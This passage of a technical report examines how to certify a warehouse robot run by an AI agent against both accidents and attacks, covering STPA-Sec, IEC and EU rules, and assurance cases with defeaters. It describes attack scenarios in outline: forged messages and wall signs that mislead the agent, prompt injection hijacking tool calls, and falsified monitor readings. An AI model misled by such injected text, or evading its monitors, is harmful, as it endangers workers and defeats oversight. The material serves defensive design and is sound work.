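If *b* is 1 in 1,000, or about nine hours in a year of continuous use, the rate is about 1 in 500, twice the rate in the safety assessment. By comparison, the intruders at Petro Rabigh kept their access for two months after the first shutdown.

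In another message a day later, Ladkin objected that complete separation leaves nobody to resolve contradictory requirements. He gave the example of an airport terminal that has to stay open day and night to keep its vending machines available, but for security should open only when guards are on duty. Even if each engineer does their own job well, the contradiction remains until someone compares the two sets of requirements.

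Safety and security teams may not notice a contradiction if they use the same words differently. *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2019) lists around 60 terms with multiple definitions in the IEC's safety and security standards. For about half of these terms, the definitions differ moderately to significantly. The table of such terms in the technical report IEC TR 63069 contains 12, and six of those have only one definition.

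The best reply to Ladkin is that every safety assessment depends on conditions that someone else looks after. The engineer who calculates the robot's stopping distance assumes a dry floor and regular brake maintenance, but doesn't manage the cleaners or the technicians. A safety engineer who tried to judge firewalls as well would probably do it badly. The published report also has clauses on trade-off analysis and on a higher-level risk assessment that covers both safety and security. Ladkin's second objection, made before publication, therefore applies less to the report than to a complete separation of the two fields.

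However, unlike with a wet floor, nobody can see whether every relevant countermeasure works. Security specialists don't usually assume that they all do. According to IET's code, many security standards include detection and response because a sufficiently motivated and capable attacker is expected to defeat the protective measures. The safety team has little reason to trust those measures more than the people who built them do. The trade-off clauses are in a technical report, which Ladkin notes can only make recommendations. IET adds that the first manager safety and security teams share is often so senior that they may lack the technical knowledge to settle a dispute.

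Designers can keep the division of labour and still replace the general assumption with specific conditions. For the braking controller, the security team might state that:

- only an update signed with the manufacturer's key can change the program;
- the agent's computer can send only a speed and a steering angle;
- nobody can change the settings without a physical key at the robot;
- these protections cover outsiders with network access, but not a dishonest technician.

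With a list of the security conditions that safety depends on, the safety team can work out what the robot would do if each condition failed, and the security team can report when one does. The safety team needs to revisit its analysis after a new attack tool appears only if the tool breaks a condition on the list. One engineer should also have the authority and technical knowledge to settle conflicts between the teams.

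### Insecure parts in a safe system

In *The interaction between safety and security*, Hankin (2017) reports that some engineers dispute the claim that an insecure system can't be safe. They argue that a system can contain insecure components without becoming unsafe if the way it uses them limits their effects. The helicopter in the HACMS trials is good evidence for this, because it flew safely even though attackers had compromised some of its subsystems.

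The warehouse robot depends on the same idea, since nobody can guarantee that its agent will resist every forged message. The two views are compatible if "secure" refers to the components that a given safety function relies on. Braking needs a secure controller but not a secure agent. An engineer who takes the slogan to mean that every component must be secure might spend the budget on the agent and leave the maintenance server exposed.

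But containment works only for the hazards that the designers built it to address. The braking controller limits how badly a compromised agent can hurt someone in the aisle, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaving a drum of solvent beside the battery chargers. To claim that an insecure part is harmless, designers have to go through the hazards one at a time and show what stops that part from causing each of them.

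### STPA-Sec on one command

A joint method for safety and security can help with these dependencies and conflicts. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control, in which a controller gives a command that is wrong for the situation or doesn't give a necessary one. In 2013 William Young and Leveson proposed STPA-Sec, which extends the method to attacks. Analysts first identify the losses that the owners can't accept, and consider attackers only later.

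Suppose a worker has pressed the robot's stop button and is reaching under the robot from behind, out of the scanner's view, to free a piece of plastic wrap. The command to analyse is "resume", which the agent sends to restart the robot.

1. **Losses.** The analysts and the warehouse's managers agree on what they want to prevent, such as an injury, a theft or a long shutdown.
2. **Hazards.** They identify the conditions that could lead to each loss. For the injury, one hazard is that the robot moves while someone is reaching under it.
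3. **Control structure.** They draw who commands whom. The supervisor instructs the agent, the agent commands the navigation software, and the navigation software sends its commands through the braking controller to the motors. Sensor readings and staff messages travel back.
4. **Unsafe commands.** They ask when "resume" would be dangerous. It is dangerous if the agent sends it while the worker's arm is under the robot. It can also be dangerous if the agent *doesn't* send it while the robot is blocking a fire exit.
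5. **Causal scenarios.** They look for reasons why the robot might start at the wrong moment, whether through an accident or an attack.
6. **Requirements.** They write a requirement that rules out each scenario.

The table shows what the last two steps might produce for the worker's arm.

| Accident | Attack | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's "all clear" was about another robot | Someone forges an "all clear" message to the agent | The controller ignores "resume" until someone turns a reset switch on the robot |
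| The network delays an old "resume", which arrives after a new stop | An attacker records a "resume" and sends it again later | Each "resume" carries the number of the stop it ends, protected by an authentication code |
| A dip in the power supply restarts the controller | An attacker forces the controller to restart | The controller always starts with the brake on |

In each row, the same requirement deals with both the accident and the attack, so the analysts avoid the problem of estimating how often someone will forge a message. The reset switch protects the worker even if an attacker fully controls the agent, because the agent can't turn the switch.

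The method can also reveal conflicts, because it collects the requirements for one command in one place. The reset switch makes the fire exit problem worse, since someone now has to walk through smoke to the robot before it can move. The lever that frees a trapped foot also helps here, because the first person to reach the exit can push the robot aside. The analysts should then treat the switch as a new command and repeat the questions. For example, one worker might turn it while another is still reaching under the robot.

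STPA-Sec depends on the drawing in the third step. If the analysts leave out the maintenance server, they will probably miss every scenario that starts there. The method doesn't calculate the remaining risk or provide a way to choose between conflicting requirements. It suits the robot better than a general office assistant. The robot accepts only a few kinds of command, so analysts can examine them all, but an agent that can run any program has too many possible commands to examine individually.

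### How rarely research on agents covers both

Few studies of AI agents address both safety and security. In the survey *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related autonomous systems, and counted 61 as mainly about safety. Of these, 23 dealt with functional safety, such as hazard analysis and safe stops, and 29 with adversarial security, such as prompt injection and misuse of tools. Only nine, or about 15%, addressed both.

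Mirto and colleagues point out that an injected instruction can create a physical hazard by hijacking a tool call, and that a safe stop has to work during an attack. They don't assume that a defence against prompt injection will still work when engineers combine it with a safe-stop procedure.

The count measures how much researchers published, not the quality of their work, and one person chose which papers to include. The search also ended in March 2026, a month before Steinberg and Gal's study of false alarms. A different selection could have produced a small number other than nine. The papers' methods differ sharply too. Six of the 61 tested a system in a continuous loop with a real or simulated physical process. Five of those six were about functional safety, and one was about both functional safety and attacks. None of the 29 papers on attacks alone ran such a test, so they provide little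 evidence about how a machine would move after a successful attack.

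## What standards and laws require for certification

A company that buys the warehouse robot relies on a certificate from someone who has checked the braking controller against a standard, because the company can't repeat the hazard analysis or trace every wire to the controller. Engineers wrote most of these standards with accidental faults in mind, and standards bodies and lawmakers are still working out what to add about attacks and AI.

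### What a certifier examines

Independent certification bodies, not the IEC, check products against IEC standards, according to the foreword to the IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023). For components built to IEC 61508, the certifier is often one of the TÜVs, a group of German inspection companies, according to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the software firm Gofore.

An assessor of the braking controller would want to see at least:

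- what the controller must do in each hazardous situation, and how quickly;
- how the engineers calculated its failure rate;
- how they wrote, reviewed and tested the program, and whether they were competent to do so;
- what the buyer must do for the certificate to apply, such as fitting a certain type of brake and testing it every year.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, so using a controller sold as "SIL 2" does not make the robot's braking SIL 2. Suppose the scanner has 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the controller 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the brake 5 × 10⁻⁷. Each rate is within the SIL 2 range, but the robot fails to stop if any of the three fails, so the rates add up to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1.

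A fixed safety layer suits this kind of examination. The assessor can examine one version of the program, with its two inputs from the agent and its few settings, and the controller will still run that version next year. The agent's model provider may replace the model every few months, and the warehouse may connect a new tool at any time. Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question. An assessor can report the agent's test results, but they apply only to that model with those tools, and nobody can list all the text the agent might read.

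### Reliability levels and attacker levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, has its own four grades, called security levels (SLs). Each level describes the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
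| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and knowledge of industrial control systems |
| 4 | An attacker with the same knowledge, extensive resources and high motivation |

Designers can set a separate security level (SL) for each of seven groups of requirements, including authentication, system integrity and restricted data flow. The braking controller might need SL 3 for system integrity, because a changed setting can injure someone, but only SL 1 for confidentiality, because its distance readings are not very sensitive.

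SIL 2 and SL 2 measure different things, despite the shared number. Suppose a braking function has 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which falls within SIL 2, and a company runs 200 robots for 4,000 hours a year each. The company should expect 0.4 dangerous failures a year across the fleet, or one every two and a half years. SL 2 can't be used to calculate a similar figure, because it describes a type of attacker but not how many there are or how often they will try. An attacker with one working method might also disable all 200 brakes on the same day.

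A controller can therefore have a high SIL and a low SL, for example if its hardware is reliable but its maintenance port has no password. A controller that is well protected against attack but has a relay that often sticks can have a high SL and a low SIL. Converting one level into the other would require a rate of successful attacks, and Ladkin's argument against fixed attack probabilities applies to any such rate. Designers consider how badly the hazard could hurt someone when choosing both levels. A severe hazard may justify a high SIL and a high SL, but designers still have to show that they have achieved each one.

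### What IEC 61508 asks about malicious action

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains only a few clauses on security. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes them in full, and they amount to this:

1. The hazard analysis *shall* cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action".
2. If the analysis finds that a security threat is reasonably foreseeable, engineers *should* analyse the threats.
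3. If they identify threats, they *should* look for vulnerabilities and specify security requirements.
4. The safety manual for a software component *shall* give details of any security measures its developers may have taken against listed threats.

In IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The chapter concludes that the standard doesn't require any specific action to make a system secure. The chapter lists weaknesses that investigators found at nuclear plants, such as factory-set passwords, undocumented internet connections and staff charging their phones from control-room computers, and argues that the standard's clauses would not eliminate any of them. After noting that someone might tamper with the braking controller, its maker could leave the factory password in place and still claim to follow the standard.

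According to a note to the hazard clause, engineers should consider whether false activation of a safety function could create a new hazard, as when the robot stops in front of a fire exit.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, has stricter clauses. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the safety system and a design that can withstand the risks identified. It also requires staff to use a documented, secured process to switch write access to the system on or off. The key that made tampering easier at Petro Rabigh controlled the same kind of access. But the chapter points out that the standard gives no guidance on who should have this access.

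The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains current, but a third edition is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, on software, on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1, which covers general requirements, closed on 13 November, but IEC's entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

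The new text does not change the approach to security much. According to IEC's summary, it sets requirements on malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis. For everything else, it refers readers to IEC 62443 and the ISO/IEC 27000 family, and to IEC TR 63069 for coordinating safety with security. An earlier draft, which the British standards body BSI posted for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, was more forceful. It called protective measures "essential" in all relevant phases of a system's life once an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable cyber risk. IEC's summary doesn't repeat that sentence, so the final wording may differ.

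Leaving the details to security specialists is reasonable for the same reasons as dividing the work between safety and security teams. But it lets a manufacturer advertise a certificate for IEC 61508 alone, so a warehouse that wants protection against attackers has to ask separately which parts of IEC 62443 an assessor checked, and to what level.

### Standards for machines and for AI

IEC TS 63074, published in 2023, applies IEC 62443 to the safety controls of machines. It covers deliberate attacks that could stop a machine from operating safely, and has sections on remote access, wireless links and portable devices. It clearly covers an attacker who reaches the braking setting through the maintenance server.

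The specification leaves out physical tampering, such as rewiring a safety control or swapping its parts, and threats that don't affect safety. It therefore doesn't cover someone who unplugs the scanner or uses a forged order to steal phones. It is less clear whether it covers a misdirected solvent drum, which creates a hazard while every safety control works normally. The specification focuses on the controls, so a manufacturer could follow it closely without considering such a case.

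ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance on AI and functional safety rather than requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. The robot's braking controller is an ordinary safety function, and a route filter built on a language model would be AI inside a safety function.

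Requirements are due in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The German standards body DIN lists the first part, on requirements, as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, but not a full set of security requirements.

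The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. It sorts AI software into three classes:

- **Class I** covers techniques that engineers can develop and review fully under existing safety standards, and the draft applies to them directly.
- **Class II** covers techniques that need additional methods, and the draft applies to them only in combination with TS 22440.
- **Class III** covers techniques for which no adequate methods exist. The draft doesn't extend to this software, though a SIL can still describe the hardware that runs it.

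A large language model that makes safety decisions would probably belong in class III today. A certifier could then grade the processor it runs on but not its decisions.

### What EU law requires of the robot

Safety requirements for machines are law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Some older documents give the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected. According to TÜV NORD's guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no period in which both apply.

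Annex III of the Regulation contains two sets of duties relevant to attacks. The first, in section 1.1.9, concerns protection against corruption. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must protect the software and data on which safety depends against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in them. A physical key for the braking setting and a record of each change would meet much of this requirement.

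Section 1.2.1 sets out the duties on control systems. Where the risks warrant it, a control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazardous situation. It must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software for five years. If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.

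A forged wall sign is hard to fit into these categories. It doesn't connect a device to the robot or alter stored data, so section 1.1.9 probably doesn't cover it. Section 1.2.1 might, if the forgery is foreseeable and leads to a hazard. If the sign only makes the robot deliver a pallet to a thief's van, neither section applies, because nobody is in danger.

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them cover machine-learning systems that carry out safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A braking controller with fixed rules is in neither, although it may still need an outside assessment under other rules. It is unclear whether a learned route filter counts as self-evolving if its model changes only during updates. Manufacturers complained that this uncertainty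 made it hard to choose a design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

Four industry associations asked the European Commission to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity duties until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by the machine tool makers' association CECIMO, argues that the necessary standards won't be ready until late 2026 and that firms would have to comply twice. According to IBF Solutions, the associations put the cost at over a million euros per platform.

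The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any delay. It argues that the hazards of remote access have been known since the 2006 directive, and that firms which have done nothing since the new rules were announced wouldn't use extra time either. The danger isn't new, as the unions say, but without a finished standard a manufacturer can't be sure what an inspector will accept. Unless the law changes in the next few weeks, the January date stands.

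### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, their providers must also take measures against attacks specific to AI, such as manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

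The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

The amendment also means that Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act.

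Whether the new requirements will cover a part of the robot depends partly on what counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned route filter meets this test, but the agent does not, because its purpose is to deliver goods and the amendment's preamble says that automation and convenience are not safety functions. However, a component also qualifies if its failure endangers people or property, as the agent's would if it left solvent beside the battery chargers. To treat the agent as outside the definition, a manufacturer would have to argue that something else prevents the fire.

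Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a product's safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment under its own safety law. A robot that relies on a fixed controller for all its safety functions might therefore fall outside the high-risk category.

| EU law | Warehouse robot | Purely software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Doesn't apply, unless the software is sold as a safety component for a machine |
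| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies indirectly to high-risk AI, through new machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Applies from 2 December 2027 if the agent's use is on the high-risk list |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies to networked products from 11 December 2027 | Applies from the same date to software sold as a product |

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes agents that screen job applicants, but generally not agents that pay a company's suppliers. A payment agent may handle large sums, yet Article 15 would place no duty on its provider. The Cyber Resilience Act's duties to report attacks have applied since 11 September 2026, but that Act deals with product security and doesn't cover whether a payment was authorised.

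### Should a language model make safety decisions?

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance for the owners of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Nine cyber and security agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA, issued it in December 2025. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, so the advice also suits a warehouse robot.

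The agencies advise owners to send data out of the plant to an AI system instead of giving the system lasting access to the plant. They want a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI performs badly. Their strongest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They cite reliability, because a model can invent a plausible but false answer.

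Certification is another reason. According to the same guidance, the reasons for an AI system's decisions can be difficult to trace, and AI may not meet industry's rigorous safety standards. An attacker can also mislead a language model with text, which is not possible with a pressure switch. Where written rules exist, a short program can apply them without a model, as in the experiment by Taukoor and colleagues.

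One argument against the restriction is that a language model may recognise hazards that nobody has written a rule for. The restriction may also make safety worse if it leaves the judgement to a busy person, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped far fewer dangerous commands than a classifier did. According to BSI's rationale for TS 22440, AI is already starting to be used in safety-critical systems, such as autonomous mobile robots, and existing standards don't fully cover this use.

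The agencies also don't report any measurements, and their argument that relies on models inventing answers will weaken as models improve. Better models help less with certification, because an assessor still can't test attacks nobody has thought of.

On balance, the restriction is right for any function that a certificate or a speed limit depends on. It shouldn't be read as a ban on learned guards that can only reject an action, because the certified brake doesn't depend on them. But a fixed program should decide how the robot stops after a rejection, so that a misled model can't leave it blocking a fire exit.

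### Recertification after a change

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was assessed. According to iTeh Standards, the Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment when a substantial physical or digital modification affects safety. A change that the manufacturer foresaw and planned for doesn't count as substantial, so a robot maker has good reason to include future model updates in its first risk assessment.

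The AI Act has a similar trigger. A provider that has put a high-risk system on the market before the new duties begin can keep selling the same model of system without meeting them, unless the design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone. The amendment's preamble gives no examples of a significant change. Replacing an agent's language model probably is one, while a small security patch probably isn't, but a provider who is unsure may delay a patch that users need.

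How much work a change causes depends on how well the designers separated the safety layer from the agent.

| Change | What engineers need to examine again |
|---|---|
| A new language model | The agent's resistance to prompt injection, but not the brake, if the controller still accepts only a speed and a steering angle |
| A new tool, such as one that opens fire doors | The hazards that the tool creates, and the permissions for using it |
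| A new braking program or setting | The braking function and its certificate |
| A newly published attack | Every security condition that the attack might break, although nothing in the robot has changed |

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose checking compliance continuously instead of only after known changes. Certification would define a region B of acceptable states, which includes the robot's behaviour and the surroundings in which assessors tested it. If S(t) is the state at time t, the measure of compliance is

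Δ(t) = the shortest distance from S(t) to any point in B.

The distance is zero while the robot stays inside the certified region. Suppose assessors certified the robot for aisles that up to 20 people use each hour, and the warehouse then hires more staff until 26 people use them each hour. The distance is now six people an hour. If the permitted margin is three, the distance exceeds it and someone has to act.

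If the model or the robot's performance has drifted, the operator restricts what the robot may do and tests it again. If the surroundings have changed, as in the busy aisle, the old certificate is no longer a valid reference, and the robot needs either recertification for the new conditions or a smaller permitted area. Restrictions take effect automatically, but only a person can lift them or extend the robot's authority.

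Eide and Holt base the robot's authority on its worst confirmed behaviour, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure. A single bad reading doesn't count until a repeat or a check of its origin confirms it. Otherwise, the robot would gradually lose all its authority to false readings. If one reading in 1,000 is wrongly low, for instance, there is a 95% chance of at least one such error in 3,000 readings.

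An attacker can also target the monitor, falsifying its readings to hide real drift or to force the robot to stop at a dangerous moment. The proposal calls for redundant monitors that check one another, but it does not specify whether the mechanism that withdraws the robot's authority is a safety function that needs a safety integrity level (SIL).

Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have no empirical validation or tested thresholds. They also say that engineers would have to infer the distance from many indirect measurements, so it isn't really a single number. A warehouse could use the proposal as a list of things to monitor but couldn't yet give a certifier evidence that the monitoring works.

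The scheme measures changes in the model, its abilities, its performance and its surroundings, but not in what attackers know. When someone publishes a new way to forge "all clear" messages, neither the robot nor the warehouse changes, so Δ(t) stays at zero. An attack that causes harm while the robot stays within its limits may not change Δ(t) either, because a robot that delivers solvent to the wrong place can drive exactly as it did in its certification tests.

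The operator therefore needs something outside the robot to trigger a reassessment. IEC TS 63074 has an annex on events that should prompt a new security risk assessment. When a new attack is published, the security team can check it against its list of conditions for the braking controller. If the attack needs a physical key at the robot, the certificate can stand. If it works through the update service, the operator shouldn't rely on the certificate until the manufacturer has a fix and an assessor has checked it.

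## An assurance case for an agent under attack

A security team can judge whether a new attack matters to the braking controller only if someone has written down what the controller's safety depends on. Engineers record this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated setting. A case about safety alone is called a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale.

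### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and colleagues define a claim as an assertion put forward for general acceptance, such as "the robot brakes in time". Evidence might be a record of 500 test stops. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the tests used the same floor and speeds as the warehouse. A broad claim usually has to be split into subclaims before evidence can support it directly. An assumption is a claim that the case accepts without justification.

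A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false. Brake pads wear out, for instance.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Someone may have edited the test log.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. All 500 stops may have been with an empty robot, and a loaded one takes longer to stop.

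According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Vague defeaters make this impossible. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". It proposes a standard card for each defeater, which records what the defeater challenges, why it matters, which events could trigger it, how engineers have responded and what risk remains.

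Claims about successful attacks can have defeaters too. In 2013 Hugo Teso told a security conference that an Android phone could hijack an airliner, and demonstrated the attack on a flight simulator. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that this evidence doesn't support the claim, because the simulator didn't represent certified flight systems realistically.

### Adding attackers to an existing safety case

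The method that Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2013 is for systems that already have a safety case. It has four steps:

1. Write out the existing case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Go through the claims and ask how an attacker could affect each one.
3. Look for security controls that could support the affected claims.
4. Work out how those controls change the design, then go through the case again.

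In parallel, the analysts carry out a risk assessment. They identify possible attackers, develop specific attack scenarios from them, and concentrate on those with the worst consequences.

The paper applies the method to an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The original top claim was that the device, once installed, delivers its service acceptably.

| Original claim | Effect of adding attackers |
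|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | The case must describe the attackers, and gains claims that the device keeps information confidential and doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems |
| It will cope with future events | Future events now include attacks, and stronger attackers may shorten the device's working life |
| Its configuration is correct | The wording stays the same, but the details now include independent checks and restricted access to the configuration tools |
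| The supplier delivers a device equivalent to the one assessors tested | The wording stays the same, but the claim becomes much more important |
| The makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | The claim now covers the development process and the organisations involved, as well as the product |

For the configuration claim, the third step produced a list of controls from a NIST catalogue, such as dividing a sensitive task between two people. A reader who compared only the wording of the old and new claims would miss this change. The example contains no real evidence, so it shows where attackers affect an assurance case but not how convincing the revised case would be.

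A group at McMaster University in Canada is stricter about starting from safety. In 2018 it built an assurance case for vehicle software updates that treated safety and security as equals. The case helped it find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates, but the group later doubted the equal treatment. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023), Bandur, Lawford and colleagues instead finish the safety case first, then search it for anything an attacker could make false.

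They demonstrate this on the safety case for a fast-food coffee cup, which assumed that the cup contained no toxic material and so could concentrate on burns. That assumption is doubtful if someone wants to poison customers. They first added separate security claims about restricting access to the storeroom, vetting the people who enter it and protecting the packages from tampering. This was simple, but it left safety and security in separate "silos", with duplicated claims and less chance of noticing conflicts. They then merged the safety and security claims. For example, the weekly check for damp or crushed cups became a check for both damage and tampering, done by at least two people who leave a record that nobody can alter.

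The McMaster method covers only attacks that affect safety, and the paper states that it isn't a full security analysis. The paper leaves a comparison with the equal treatment to future work.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a cross-industry association of engineers, published guidance on combined cases in March 2025. The guidance, *Security Informed Safety* (2025), uses a framework from a thesis by Johnson, in which safety and security specialists work separately but exchange information at set points. This keeps the division of labour discussed earlier, though a conflict may go unnoticed until the next exchange. The guidance also leaves some of the hardest work undone. According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, advice on trading safety risks against security risks was still in development in 2025, and work on matching the two fields' terms was on hold.

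The three approaches fit together reasonably well for the warehouse robot. Its brake already has a safety case, so the engineers can search it for claims that an attacker could make false, as the McMaster group does. They can also describe the attacker explicitly, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, and use the Club's exchanges to keep the result up to date.

### The robot's top claim

The top claim of the robot's case is:

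*While working in the stated building, the robot never strikes a person at more than 0.3 m/s, even if the stated attacker tries to make it do so.*

The speed in the claim is the robot's own speed at contact, because anyone can walk into a parked robot. With the braking figures used earlier, the controller brakes when a person is 3.3 m away, which is just enough distance for the robot to stop before it touches someone walking towards it. If the brake's deceleration falls from 2 to 1.9 m/s², the robot would touch that person at about 0.2 m/s. At 1.7 m/s², the contact speed would be over 0.4 m/s, and the claim would be false. Technicians therefore measure the deceleration in a full stop every month and take the robot out of service if it is below 1.9 m/s².

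The stated building is one named warehouse with dry, level floors. Barriers prevent people from stepping out less than 3.3 m in front of the robot.

The engineers can describe the attacker using a scale that Bloomfield and colleagues developed for assessing smart devices. At level A, the attacker has no access to the system and may be running programs that others wrote. At level B, the attacker has physical access and might be, for example, an engineer who plugs in a maintenance console without permission. A level C attacker has a basic understanding of security, uses standard tools and public information, and can influence insiders with routine skills. Attackers at levels D and E are experts with inside information, and those at level E can also build new tools and large test facilities.

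The robot's assurance case assumes level C and an attacker who already controls the agent's computer and the warehouse network, so the case doesn't depend on how often prompt injection works. It doesn't cover levels D and E or the two technicians who hold the controller's key.

Hardware can still fail by chance. The original safety case allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and the top claim is subject to that limit. The case gives no rate for attacks.

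### Subclaims for the braking function

The first subclaim, taken from the original safety case, is that the controller stops the robot in time if nobody interferes with it and its readings are correct. Test stops and the failure calculations support this subclaim. One defeater is a worn brake, which the monthly measurement addresses.

The engineers find another defeater only when they consider malice. They chose the 3.3 m distance assuming that people walk, but an attacker could set off the fire alarm and make them run. If someone ran towards the robot at 3 m/s, it would still be moving at about 1 m/s when it hit them. The engineers therefore wire the alarm to the controller, which limits the robot to 0.5 m/s when the alarm sounds. At that speed, the robot can stop in under half a second, before a runner reaches it. People might still run when there is no alarm. The warehouse accepts this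 risk and reduces it with a site rule.

The table gives a subclaim for each way a breach could defeat the brake.

| Subclaim | Type of breach | Main evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program:** the controller runs only the program that assessors examined | Disabling | Proof that the start-up code rejects a program without a valid signature | The manufacturer keeps its signing key secret |
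| **Settings:** the attacker can't change the controller's settings | Disabling | Inspection and attack testing of the maintenance port | The two technicians are honest |
| **Commands:** nothing can drive the motors except through the controller | Disabling, by going around the brake | Inspection of the wiring | Nobody rewires the robot unnoticed |
| **Readings:** the attacker can't hide a person from the controller | Deceiving | Attack testing with mirrors, dark cloth and laser light | Nobody can deceive the laser and ultrasonic sensors together |
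| **Loss of control:** the brake closes if the controller loses power or readings, or stops responding | Disabling | Fault injection, in which engineers cause each failure while the robot drives | The spring in the brake is sound |
| **False stops:** repeated false stops don't lead staff to bypass the brake | False activation | Operating records of stops, causes and repairs | Staff report what they do |

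**Program.** The proof covers every program that someone might try to load, but it has two important defeaters. First, the signature method may become breakable. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods weaken over a device's long service life, so the engineers make the method replaceable and set a date to review it. Second, the delivered controller may differ from the one the assessors examined. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assessing the devices that a site receives, and hiding the destination from the supplier so that nobody can prepare a special version.

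An inspector might trace every wire on one robot and find that commands can reach the motors by only one route. The other robots may be wired differently, so someone has to inspect each one. The motor electronics may also have a wireless diagnostic link, which tracing the wires wouldn't reveal. The radio has to be removed, because if it were only turned off in the settings, someone could turn it back on.

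**Readings.** The robot has a laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor on separate wires, and the controller acts on the shorter distance, so an attacker has to deceive both. One defeater is that a dark quilted coat might deceive both without any attacker, since dark cloth reflects little laser light and padding absorbs sound. The engineers test with such clothing and increase the sensors' sensitivity until both detect it. The other defeater is that a different attacker may think of something the testers didn't. Further testing can't refute this, for the reasons given earlier about attack tests, so the warehouse has to accept it as a residual risk and watch for newly published attack methods.

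**Loss of control.** The engineers may have tested only one failure at a time, whereas an attacker can combine them. Twelve kinds of failure make only 66 pairs, so the engineers can test every pair. A second defeater is that the robot might start moving again when the power returns, while someone is reaching under it. The reset switch described earlier prevents this.

The subclaim about false stops depends on people, and its evidence is the weakest. False stops are a realistic danger. SICK (2026), a manufacturer of safety laser scanners, disclosed a flaw in some models that could, under specific conditions, put the scanner into a safe error state until someone restarts it. Staff who face this ten times a day may fit a bypass without recording it, which makes the operating records less reliable. Seals on the brake wiring make a bypass visible. Records from quiet months are also doubtful evidence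 of how staff behave during an attack. The warehouse can run an exercise with many false stops, but it has to accept some remaining doubt.

### The subclaim that fails

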